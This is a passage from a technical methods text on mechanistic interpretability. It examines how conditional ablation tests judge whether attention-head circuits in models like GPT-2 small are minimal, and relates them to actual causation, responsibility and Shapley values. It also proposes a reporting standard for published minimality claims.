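The replacement value also matters. In a related experiment, the edge-test researchers removed whole circuits from GPT-2 small. When they replaced activations with those from prompts containing other names or dates, removing the entire model did less harm than removing only the indirect object or greater-than circuit. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation. The choice of replacement value could easily change a verdict on a few weak edges too.

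K can explain a narrower set of cases. An edge that carries a backup's signal may do nothing while the primary components work, so the edge test will classify it as superfluous. The same edge might matter if the analyst removed the name movers first.

Two small experiments would distinguish between these explanations. The first tests all 26 heads with K empty, keeping Wang and colleagues' ablation and threshold. This takes 27 values of F, one for the circuit and one for each removal. Any head that fails passed the original test only because of K. The second retests the 20% of edges that could be removed, this time with the name movers or another class of heads in K. Edges whose effect grows are probably part of the backup mechanism, while those whose effect stays near zero for every K can be deleted.

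*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* criticises Wang and colleagues' tests for requiring an exhaustive search over circuits and for lacking a reference distribution. The second criticism is right. The first applies to completeness and to showing that a component fails the minimality test, but showing that a component passes requires only one set K of other components such that removing the component after K has a large effect.

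### Testing every subset

Senthil Kumar's tests of the 19 small circuits from retrained models apply the strict definitions directly, because they cover every possible choice of edges to keep, 5,952 in all. Eleven of the circuits contained no smaller faithful circuit, so they are subset-minimal. Of the other eight, seven had only one to three unnecessary edges, and one kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

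The reported sizes imply that this worst case was an indirect object circuit in Gemma-3-1B, and that it alone accounts for 4,096 of the 5,952 choices. The same 4,096 measurements would be enough to score each of its 12 edges with all 2,048 sets K. These scores would show whether the nine extra edges are backups, which the conditional test should keep, or have no effect under any condition.

All six circuits for continuing repeated sequences were subset-minimal, as were three of six for docstrings, but only two of seven for indirect objects. The subset-minimal circuits tended to be smaller, with a median of 3 edges compared with 6.5 for the rest.

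These tests can establish that a circuit is subset-minimal, but not that it is the smallest possible, because a smaller circuit could exist elsewhere in the model. The tests used 200 prompts and accepted any subset within five percentage points of full accuracy. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 points at 95% accuracy, so a few of the thousands of subsets could pass by chance despite being slightly too inaccurate. Some circuits may therefore be closer to minimal than they appear.

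Only weaker tests were feasible on larger circuits. Senthil Kumar removed edges one at a time and counted those whose removal lowered accuracy by at least five points. The median share of such edges was 100% in circuits of up to eight edges, but across all sizes the medians for the four tasks ranged from 2.5% to 15%. In the largest docstring circuit, no edge met the threshold. Yet removing a whole docstring circuit from the otherwise intact model lowered median accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while removing as many random edges left it at 0.97. Single removals thus make nearly every edge look unnecessary, even though the circuit as a whole is necessary.

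Some of those edges may have effects below five points, but others depend on one another. In 48 of the runs, Senthil Kumar removed every pair of edges, 169,476 ablations in total, and compared the effect of removing both edges with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Every circuit had at least one interacting pair, and the median number of interacting partners per edge was 7.4.

In 87% of the strong interactions, the joint damage was smaller than the sum. He suggests that removing one edge can use up much of the margin between the right answer and its rivals, leaving less for the second removal to take away. By the identity given earlier, the interaction is then negative, so putting one edge in K makes the other look less important. Conditioning on a single partner would have raised an edge's effect in at most 13% of the strongly interacting pairs, so for circuits like these, putting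 one arbitrary partner in K is more likely to lower an edge's measured effect than to raise it.

That share may be unusually low, because the pruning tends to delete backups. In GPT-2 small, the condensed indirect object circuit has 24 heads. It keeps all three name movers but only five of the eight backups, and it has no previous token heads. An equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model has 61 heads and keeps seven of the eight backups. Senthil Kumar attributes this to the ranking, which comes from the intact model, where backups contribute little. Conditioning may help more often in circuits that still have their backups.

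## Interpreting a pass: possible contribution, actual causation and average contribution

A pass shows that performance depends on v when some set K of other components is ablated. If this holds only for non-empty K, v may do nothing in the intact network. The clearest case is Niels and Iván's toy network, where B2 is inactive as long as B1 works but passes with the same score as B1.

A pass is therefore evidence of what v could contribute. What v contributes when no components have been removed is a separate question, similar to asking what caused a particular outcome, which theories of actual causation address. Tests under these theories also change the background before checking whether the outcome depends on an event, but with stricter limits on the changes than in the conditional test.

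### Arsonists and rock throwers

Under the simplest test of causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Removing one component from an intact circuit applies the same idea. The test fails when causes are redundant. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest, where either match is enough to burn it down. If only one match had been dropped, the forest would still have burned, so the test counts neither match as a cause.

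Their 2005 definition solves this by allowing a contingency, meaning a hypothetical change to other events. An event X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some contingency, (a) the outcome would not have happened without X, and (b) it would still have happened with X. Part (b) must hold even if we make only some of the contingency's changes, and even if we reset any of the remaining variables to the values they actually had.
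3. X has no superfluous parts.

The first arsonist's match is a cause because, in the contingency where the second arsonist drops no match, the forest burns with the first match and survives without it. By symmetry, the second match is also a cause. If the forest burns only when both arsonists drop a match, each match is a cause without any contingency. The first scenario has the same structure as the OR circuit, and the second has the same structure as the AND circuit.

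Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, permits only contingencies that hold other variables at their actual values. The second arsonist did drop a match, so we can't consider what would happen without that match. Under this definition, the two matches together are the cause of the fire, and each is only part of a cause. When the fire needs both matches, each is a full cause. The 2015 definition therefore distinguishes OR from AND, which the 2005 definition does not.

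Part (b) matters when one potential cause acts before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the outcome would have depended on Billy, so part (a) alone would make his throw a cause. Part (b) excludes his throw because if we remove Suzy's throw but keep the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle survives even though Billy threw.

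The 2015 definition gives the same result more directly. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because the bottle shatters without it no matter which actual facts we hold fixed.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these ideas to neural networks. He distinguishes overdetermination, in which several sufficient causes act at once, from preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. He classes backup heads as preemption and says single ablations would find the primary component and miss only the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. In the toy network, B1 and B2 both score 0 when removed alone, so single ablations miss both.

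### Which definition the ablation test resembles

Ablating K changes components' outputs from their actual values, which a contingency in the 2005 definition can also do. The conditional test is therefore closer to the 2005 definition than to the 2015 one, but it includes only part (a) of the 2005 definition. B1 and B2 behave like Suzy and Billy. B2 passes when K = {B1}, but neither definition counts it as a cause of the intact circuit's success, because B2 contributes nothing while the circuit is intact.

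Leaving out part (b) does no harm if components don't respond to one another. If, in addition, performance is all or nothing and adding a component never hurts, a pass implies causation in both the 2005 and 2015 senses. When v passes with K, the circuit works without K, so it also works when only part of K is removed. Part (b) therefore holds, and v is a cause in the 2005 sense. K ∪ {v} must contain a minimal group whose joint removal breaks the circuit. That group includes v, because removing all or part of K alone doesn't break the circuit, so v is part of a cause in the 2015 sense. In transformers, components do respond to one another through self-repair, so a pass can be a weaker condition than either kind of causation.

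Part (b) also suggests that K should be restricted so that the circuit still works after K is removed. The tests of backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 fall well short of this, because Wang and colleagues ran them when F was already down to 0.45, an eighth of the full model's performance.

None of the definitions requires a cause to be useful. Halpern proves that every version counts an event as a cause if it passes the but-for test, as the −1 node in the cancelling pair does.

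Actual causation concerns one outcome in one situation, while F is an average over prompts. A backup could be an actual cause on some prompts but not on others, and only testing each prompt separately would show this.

### Holding the background at its normal outputs

An analyst can run a test closer to the 2015 definition by recording the intact network's outputs, then removing v while holding some later components at their recorded values. In the toy network, this separates B1 from B2:

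| Component removed | Effect with the other free to respond | Effect with the other ablated | Effect with the other held at its normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The experiment in which Gong and colleagues froze the backups after removing the name movers was a test of this kind.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues generalise the method by averaging over random choices of which components to hold, because they seldom know in advance which to choose. In GPT-2 small, removing the backups as a group had an effect of 0.74, compared with 0.14 for the name movers. When the average included held components, the effects were 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers, reversing the order. The first pair of figures also shows that the eight backups, taken together, are active in the intact model.

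Holding components fixed can create unrealistic situations. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern point out that a world in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw still misses may be unreasonable. A network whose backup stays inactive after the primary is removed is just as artificial. The method also doesn't always help to find circuits. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held all the eligible components fixed during training, the resulting circuits scored worse on all three of their measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits were more specific to the task but scored worse on the other two measures.

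A simpler way to separate the two kinds of contribution is to subtract each head's effect in the intact model from its effect after the damage. Gong and colleagues did this when they ranked heads by how much their effect grew. Without the subtraction, their score for identifying the backups fell from 0.94 to 0.76, because heads that already mattered in the intact model ranked alongside those that mattered only after the damage.

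### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern grade causes by how much of the background has to change:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

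For a circuit, k can be the size of the smallest K with which v passes. A component that passes with no others removed scores 1, a component of the OR circuit scores 1/2, and one that needs three others removed scores 1/4. This version is as permissive as the test, so it gives B2 a score of 1/2, whereas Billy's degree of responsibility is 0.

The published sets K for the indirect object circuit give lower limits on each head's score, because a smaller set might have been enough. Wang and colleagues tested head 9.7 with eight others removed, so it scores at least 1/9. They tested each previous token head with the other one removed, but both exceed the 1% threshold with nothing else removed, so each scores 1. A search over all sets of up to three other heads would find every head that scores 1/4 or more.

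*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm for causal models in general that lists every actual cause of an event, partly because responsibility scores depend on such a list. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the 2015 definition to neural networks, but it treats the inputs, not the components, as possible causes.

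Responsibility measures redundancy, not the size of the effect. A head scores 1 if the effect of removing it alone barely exceeds the threshold, the same score as a head that the whole task depends on. Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If no component of a circuit scores above 1/4, and adding components never makes performance worse, the circuit still works after any three are removed.

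### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. For a circuit of n components, we can equally well remove them one by one, since each order of removal is an order of joining in reverse:

φ(v) = (1/n!) × sum over all n! orders of [F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))]

In each order, K is the set of components removed before v. The bracketed term is the effect of v given K, so the Shapley value is a weighted average of the effects that a conditional test measures.

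In the OR circuit, v's effect is 0 if it is removed first and 1 if it is removed second, so its Shapley value is 1/2, and so is w's. Shapley values always add up to the drop from the whole circuit to the empty one, which is 1 here.

A Shapley value for the nine name movers and backups would average each head's contribution over every possible order of those heads, and Wang and colleagues' chain is one such order. For the two negative heads, they published both orders. If the circuit's starting value is 2.62 and the other 24 heads stay in place, the average contributions are −0.795 for head 10.7 and −0.655 for head 11.10.

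A component whose effect is exactly zero for every K is a null player, and its Shapley value is zero. The converse doesn't hold, because positive and negative effects can average to zero. An analyst can delete all the null players together without changing the result, because each one has zero effect whichever components have already been deleted.

The guarantee is weaker when the threshold is above zero. If 18 heads each score below 1% of F(M) for every K, deleting them all changes F by less than 18% of F(M). Prakash and colleagues' pruning has no such guarantee, because a head that fails with one chosen K may pass with another.

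### Largest effect or average effect

The table compares the conditional test, which looks for the largest effect, with the Shapley value, which averages all of them. Its last row extends an earlier example, in which v or any one of three backups can do a job and the other 22 heads of a 26-head circuit are essential.

| Component | Effect alone | Largest effect | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
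| v in the OR circuit | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v in the AND circuit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| v in the sum circuit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A in the network with the cancelling pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| +1 in the same network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| v with three backups and 22 essential heads | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/59,800 |

The Shapley value is the same for OR, AND and the sum, so it doesn't distinguish a redundant component from a necessary one. It also gives each node of the useless pair 1/6, which lowers A's share even though A could do the whole task alone. In the last row, v matters only when K contains exactly v's three backups. This happens in 1 of every 59,800 orders, so an analyst who ranked heads by Shapley value would probably discard v.

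Averaging over random sets chosen by tossing a coin for each head gives a different measure, the Banzhaf index. It weights every K equally and would give v about 1/33.5 million. (*NeuroGame Transformer* (2026) uses both measures, with tokens as the players.)

The largest effect has the opposite weakness, because a far-fetched K counts as much as any other. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee after the assassin has decided not to use poison. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival because it would have been needed had there been poison, but most people disagree. The same objection applies to a head that passes only after eight others have been removed.

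As a compromise, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, average over many choices of background instead of asking whether any one of them reveals a dependence. They can give far-fetched choices little weight. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average is positive exactly when the event is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. They also warn that when only one background reveals a dependence, the many that don't can bring the average close to zero, and sampling may miss that background altogether.

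Models normally run with all their heads, so it isn't obvious which sets K should be given weight in a circuit. One way to decide would be to look for ordinary prompts on which the heads in K contribute little. If v matters on those prompts, the ablation produced a state like one the intact model enters, and v actually contributes there.

### Shapley values and group removal in real models

*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) estimates Shapley values for attention heads by switching them on and off. Exact values for N heads need 2^N evaluations, so the method samples orders in which to remove the heads and stops each one when fewer than half the heads remain. It therefore misses any contribution that appears only after more than half the heads are removed.

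An exact calculation is easy when there are few players. For example, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a single head's importance among its three input channels (the queries and keys that determine where it attends, and the values it copies). This requires only eight combinations of channels.

A head's Shapley value can be computed without ablating the head. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses measurements of heads as the players, and a separate classifier takes these measurements as input. A high value means that the head's measurement helps the classifier, but the language model may not need the head.

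Mueller recommends measuring each component by both removal and restoration, which takes less computation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the two methods in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and show why neither is enough alone. Removal understates the effect of the backup name movers, while restoration assigns almost no effect to duplicate token and previous token heads, because these need other heads to be active. Using both methods would still miss a perfectly dormant backup, because its normal output is empty and restoring it adds nothing.

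*Slaying the Hydra* tests a search that starts with large sets of heads and gradually shrinks them. On all three models, this search produced better circuits than training on single heads throughout. But on average it barely improved on ranking heads by the signed effect of removing each one. On a summary scale with a maximum of 1, the damage from removing the circuit scored 0.65 for the search and 0.64 for the ranking, and faithfulness was 0.59 for both. Interactions between heads may be essential for explaining particular heads and still have little effect on which heads an analyst finds.

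True overdetermination is harder to find than preemption. In 2024, Mueller wrote that no one had yet shown it in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up, so each one can still be detected. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies heads that favour a model's prior knowledge over what an image shows, supports him. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 such heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases removing any one head alone did not change the answer. The corresponding share in PaliGemma 3B was only 35.3%. Single removals in Qwen-VL still lowered the margin of the prior-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so the heads made partial contributions that can't be detected by counting only changed answers.

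A related problem is to find the smallest group whose joint removal destroys an ability. If adding components never impairs the ability, each member of such a group of size m has a responsibility of 1/m. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) instead fixes the number of heads and looks for the set whose removal does the most damage.

The group can be very large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much models improve at predicting text when it repeats. Removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a whole community of 443 heads, out of 1,024, destroyed 97.1%. Removing a control group of the same size, drawn from the remaining heads, destroyed 2.9%. But removing another control group, which shared 222 heads with the community,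 destroyed 90.5%, so a much smaller group might have been enough.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. In Pythia models, removing one part of a circuit left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random head outside the circuit left all of it. This is partly because Dong defines a circuit as only those components whose removal alone destroys the ability. Dong identifies them soon after the ability first appears in training, so a head with a full backup could never be included.

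## Reporting a test and judging a published one

Researchers call circuits minimal on different grounds. Some have run the conditional test, some have removed components one at a time, and some mean only that the circuit is small. Many papers leave out the information a reader needs to check the claim.

### What papers mean by minimality

Part of the confusion comes from how the literature describes the test. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a circuit is minimal if all its components are necessary, and researchers often check this by ablating components at random and measuring the change in behaviour. This description doesn't mention first removing a set K of other components. The review also gives "sparsity" as another name for minimality, but the number of components in a circuit doesn't show whether all of them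 are necessary, since even a circuit of three heads can contain a useless one.

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the indirect object task and extracted a new circuit at several stages of training. They state the conditional formula correctly, but publish the scores only as charts, without the sets K or a threshold. They write that the new circuits have higher minimality scores than the original, but without K, a reader can't tell whether this comes from a change in the heads or in the test. The scale also changed, because three passes through the training data raised the full model's logit difference from 3.56 to 11.56, and so raised 1% of F(M) from 0.036 logits to 0.12.

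A report can name K in one sentence, as *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) does for its completeness test. The model in that study is given sums whose answers are all one too high and should continue the pattern. When K is all the previous token heads, or all the heads that apply the "add one" rule, removing K makes both the circuit and the full model go back to ordinary addition.

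Van Breda and Acar (2026) cite Wang and colleagues in *Explaining the Explainer* and use the word "minimality" for a test without K. They studied a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points, and extracted 28 circuits that produce operators such as sine or addition. They ablated each component of a circuit alone and compared the result with the full model, not with the intact circuit. A component passed if performance was then at least 0.1 below the full model's.

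Under this rule, any shortfall the circuit already had counts towards the 0.1. One sine circuit scores 0.63 on new formulas and the full model scores 0.70, so a component of that circuit would need to account for only another 0.03 to pass. A component that does nothing would pass if its circuit already fell 0.1 short.

Van Breda and Acar count 13 of the 28 circuits as meeting all their criteria. Their main results table leaves out minimality because the search is supposed to guarantee it. But the search used 100 formulas per operator, and the table covers 400 others. Some components may no longer make a difference on those.

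*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also relies on single removals. It starts with a circuit of 21 neurons and repeatedly deletes the one whose removal has the least effect. A neuron with a full backup would be among the first deleted.

Bayat Makou and colleagues judge minimality by size and report that their circuits keep between 2.6% and 32.9% of the model's edges. Their search algorithm, ACDC, tests edges one by one and deletes an edge if removing it changes the output by less than a threshold τ. But it tests each edge in a larger, unfinished circuit, so an edge it keeps might be unnecessary in the final one. The printed rule instead compares τ with the circuit's total divergence from the model. With τ at most 0.0016, that rule could hardly have produced circuits whose divergence is 0.24 to 0.50, so the algorithm presumably used the increase in divergence caused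 by each removal.

Some experiments measure conditional effects without calling them that. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) ablates the heads of a circuit for syllogisms cumulatively, from the last layers to the first. Each step measures the effect of the newly removed heads given K, the set of heads already removed. As with any chain, the effects depend on the order of removal.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does the reverse, adding six heads one at a time to a model that classifies sprays of particles. The fifth head raises the score from 0.909 to 0.947, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This increase is the fifth head's effect when K contains only the sixth. The paper concludes that the fifth head works only when the first four are present, but showing this would require adding the fifth head without them.

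Other researchers test whether a group is necessary. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that predict whether a sentence continues with a person or a thing. In all four of their models, removing the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness from about 1 to below 0.1, while removing other sets of 20 reduced it far less. This shows that the group matters, but any single edge in it could still be superfluous. The researchers also deleted the circuit, searched the rest of the model for a backup, and found no strong one.

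Two of the papers, the jet-tagger study and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), acknowledge that they did not test minimality in Wang and colleagues' sense. Gao and Gao tested single heads and groups of heads, but did not test single heads after removing a group.

| Paper | Model | K | Threshold | What the paper gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | chosen by hand for each head | 1% of F(M) | K and both values of F for all 26 heads |
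| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-7B and two fine-tuned versions | up to 30% of v's group, by ranking | 1% of the performance left without K and v | the rule for K and the number of heads kept |
| Oh and Demberg | four Gemma and Llama models | not given | the same 1% rule | the number of heads kept and the accuracy |
| *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* | fine-tuned GPT-2 small | not given | not given | charts of scores |
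| van Breda and Acar | a symbolic regression transformer | empty | 0.1 below the full model | the number of circuits that pass |
| *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* | GPT-2 small and others | empty | the effects of 90% of reference edges | a chart of every edge's effect |
| Senthil Kumar | retrained language models | empty, plus every subset of 19 small circuits | 5 points of accuracy | shares of edges and circuits that pass |
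| Bayat Makou and colleagues | five Pythia models | no separate test | none | the share of edges kept |
| *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* | a jet classifier | no minimality test | none | a statement that there was no test |
| Gao and Gao | Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | no conditional test | none | a statement to that effect, with single and group effects |

Four of these papers use the conditional test, but only Wang and colleagues list K for every component. Prakash and colleagues' rule comes closest to a substitute.

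### A case: the in-context learning circuit

Gao and Gao studied how a language model learns to label sentences from examples in its prompt. A typical prompt has twelve sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after praise and "bar" after complaints, followed by an unlabeled sentence. The metric is the margin, measured in nats, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats, the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

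The paper describes a circuit made mostly of large groups of heads. About 20 "writer" heads store the class of each example at its label. About 90 "readers" find and copy the labels of sentences that match the new one. About two dozen "brakes" suppress the most recent label, much as the negative heads do in GPT-2 small.

Removing heads one at a time had little effect, but removing them in groups had a large effect. Brackets in the table give 95% intervals. The controls are random heads from the same layers.

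| Model | Heads removed | Change in margin (nats) | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | the single head with the largest cost | −0.14 | not given |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 readers | −0.74 (−0.95 to −0.55) | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 brakes | +1.39 (0.88 to 1.88) | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the single head with the largest cost | −0.09 | not given |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 readers | −0.56 (−1.01 to −0.12) | 0.00 |
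| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 brakes | +1.90 (1.12 to 2.67) | +0.12 |

In the Llama model, removing any one of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 changed the margin by at most 0.12, and for 271 of them the change was 0.03 or less. Yet removing the 24 heads ranked highest as brakes on the margin together raised it by 1.90.

It is tempting to conclude that the brakes stand in for one another, but the published figures don't quite prove it. Twenty-four heads with separate effects of 0.08 would add up to 1.92 without any interaction. Only 17 heads exceed 0.03, and at least one of those is a reader, so the brakes' separate effects can sum to at most

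16 × 0.12 + 8 × 0.03 = 2.16

This limit is above 1.90. The true sum is probably well below the limit, since few heads are likely to be at the maximum, but Gao and Gao would have to publish the sum to settle the question.

The evidence of interaction is clearer in Qwen3-4B. Removing a set of heads in layers 22 and 23 that had not yet been assigned a role lowered the margin on prompts with rare-word labels by 0.36, while the effects of removing each head alone add up to a drop of only 0.01. Removing some of these heads alone had raised the margin, but this gain disappeared once the others were gone. A conditional test would therefore give some of the heads quite different scores from a single removal.

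Gao and Gao write that no single reader or brake is necessary in the intact network. This is true if "necessary" means that the model fails without the head. It is false by Wang and colleagues' 1% standard, because removing the most important reader in Qwen3-4B lowers the margin by 0.09 nats, or 13% of the intact margin of 0.68. That reader would therefore pass with K empty. Gao and Gao also say that minimality fails in their large groups. Those groups fail the stricter test of single removals, but nobody has run the conditional test on them.

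The paper also argues that the groups have to be large. No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. This rules out a single responsible head, but it doesn't show that the circuit needs all 90 readers.

The missing test would take little work to run on the 20 readers. If K is the other 19 readers each time, the test needs only 21 values of F, one with all 20 removed and one with each reader alone left in place. But removing all 20 causes a drop about as large as the whole margin, so removing 19 might leave too little for one reader to affect. The analyst should also run the test with K as a random half of the readers.

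One of Gao and Gao's experiments suggests that the readers are not simple substitutes for one another. Removing 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 on rare-word labels. Quadrupling the output of the remaining three reduced that drop only to 0.46, and multiplying their output by eight made things worse.

### Controls and a mistake in the same study

Gao and Gao's controls are better than most. They chose each group on one sample of prompts and measured its effect on another, which guards against the selection noise described earlier. They also compared each group with random heads from the same layers. But both samples came from the same pools of sentences, so they don't test new wording. The main comparisons give only one figure per random control, which doesn't show how much results vary between random sets.

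Their later count of heads is less reliable. They removed 640 heads of Qwen3-4B one at a time and counted a head as a reader or a brake if its 95% interval excluded zero. This gave 89 readers and 56 brakes. If no head had any effect, chance alone would still produce about 16 of each.

They also document a mistake in their replacement values. To test faithfulness at the end of the prompt, they kept the outputs of the circuit's heads and replaced those of every other head. Their data listed each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and one version of the test took the replacement from the next prompt, which often had the same sentences with other labels. The replacement then carried the right classes and could help the circuit if the labels were invented, but it carried the opposite answer if they were ordinary words, because the next prompt had the two labels swapped. Their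 averages had a related fault, because they mixed prompts with different pairs of labels.

These errors moved results by up to a nat in either direction. After Gao and Gao restricted the replacements to prompts with the same pair of labels, one result for Qwen3-4B went from 0.49 above the intact model to 0.28 below it. This 0.77 change is more than five times the largest effect of any single head. In a conditional test, both runs use the same replacement values, so part of such a bias would cancel, but not necessarily all of it.

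Using averages over ordinary text as the replacement values caused a different problem. The circuit's margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79, but a random set of heads of the same size gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82. The drop is therefore not evidence that the circuit failed, because the replacement values had disrupted the model so badly that the test could no longer be used to compare sets of heads.

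### A reporting standard

A paper should state some things once: the metric, the threshold and when the researchers chose it, the ablation value and the prompts behind it, and whether the test took place in the isolated circuit or the full model. It should also give F(M) and F(C) from the same run as the scores. For each component v, it should then report the following:

1. **The set K, listed in full.** "The rest of its class" is enough only if the paper also lists the classes.
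2. **Both values of F, and the signed effect with its uncertainty.** The uncertainty should come from the effect on each prompt.
3. **The rule for choosing K and the number of sets tried.** The number should include sets that the researchers rejected.
4. **The effect with K empty.** Without it, a reader can't tell whether v needed the conditional test to pass.
5. **A random-K control.** The researchers test v again with, say, 20 random sets of the same size as K, drawn from the rest of the circuit, and report the range of effects and the performance left after removing each set.
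6. **The result on held-out prompts.** These should play no part in choosing K, and some should use new wording.

The random-K control tests whether v's effect depends on the particular heads in K. If v's effect is just as large with most random sets, the result with K is not evidence that v backs up those heads in particular. If v matters only with the chosen K, that is evidence of a specific relationship, provided that removing the random sets leaves enough performance for v to affect. The researchers also need the earlier control with heads from outside the circuit to show whether a useless component could pass.

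For a 26-head circuit with one chosen K and 20 random sets per head, the whole report needs at most

1 + 26 × (1 + 2 + 40) = 1,119

values of F. With 400 prompts each, this takes about 45 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Searching for K can take a lot of compute, but reporting the result properly does not.

### Judging a bare claim

Suppose a paper says only that its circuit is minimal. A reader can check the claim in this order:

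1. Find the formula and check that it compares two versions of the circuit, with and without v, and not the circuit with the full model.
2. Look for K in the text, the appendices and the code. If there is none, the claim rests on single removals or on size.
3. Recalculate a few scores from the two values of F. Check their signs, and check whether rounding or sampling error could move the lowest ones across the threshold.
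4. See how much performance remained after removing K. If almost nothing did, there may be a floor effect.
5. Find out how many sets the researchers tried and whether the final score comes from new prompts.
6. Look for a smaller circuit, inside the published one, that works as well.

The last check is hard to do exhaustively. Senthil Kumar managed it for circuits with at most 13 edges, but the comparable circuits from unmodified models had at least 68, with a median of 416. For circuits that large, a reader can only ask which groups, if any, the researchers tried removing.

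What the reader can conclude depends on how far the published evidence goes:

| Published evidence | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| The number or share of components | The circuit is small. |
| An effect from every single removal | No component can go on its own, but the circuit may lack backups. |
| Conditional scores without K | The researchers report passes that a reader can't check. |
| K and both values of F | Each component has the stated effect once K is gone. |
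| The same, with the number of sets tried and held-out prompts | The effects are unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of K. |
| A test of every subset | The circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit. |

The fine-tuned indirect object circuits belong in the third row, and the circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues in the first. Van Breda and Acar's circuits don't quite reach the second, because of their comparison with the full model. A circuit in a low row may have no useless parts, but a reader who needs a minimal circuit has to run the test first.

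The word "necessary" needs the same care. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search on new samples, they found circuits with different edges that did the same job. An edge can therefore be necessary in one circuit but missing from another that works equally well.

### A sample report

Heads 2.2 and 4.11 are the two previous token heads in the indirect object circuit. The published figures for 4.11 provide much of the information the standard requires.

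| Item | Entry for head 4.11 |
|---|---|
| Model and task | GPT-2 small, indirect object identification |
| Metric | average logit difference |
| Where the test took place | the isolated circuit, with all MLPs running |
| Ablation value | average over sentences of the same template with three unrelated names |
| F(M) | 3.56 |
| F(C) | 2.62 in the table of scores, but 3.10 according to the main text |
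| K | {2.2} |
| Rule for choosing K | the rest of v's class |
| Number of sets tried | not reported |
| F(C \ K) | 2.28 |
| F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) | 1.31 |
| Effect of v given K | +0.97, or 27.2% of F(M) |
| Uncertainty | ±0.01 from rounding; sampling error not reported |
| Effect with K empty | +0.87 if F(C) is 2.62, +1.35 if it is 3.10 |
| Threshold | 1% of F(M); not known whether chosen in advance |
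| Random-K control | not reported |
| Held-out prompts | not reported |

Head 4.11 clearly passes. Its effect is 27 times the threshold and has the expected sign, and the model kept nearly two thirds of its performance after K was removed. Neither rounding nor a lucky choice of K could plausibly explain an effect this large.

The head also passes when no other components have been removed (K is empty), so the conditional test wasn't needed to show that the circuit depends on it. We can't tell whether head 2.2 partly backs it up until the value of F(C) is settled.

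The missing measurements would take little work. Since K has only one member, the control can use all 24 other single heads instead of a random selection. The control, the main test and the test with K empty together need 52 values of F. On 400 new prompts, that is 20,800 runs on short sentences, which would also show which value of F(C) is right for this set-up. Only Wang and colleagues can say how many sets they tried.
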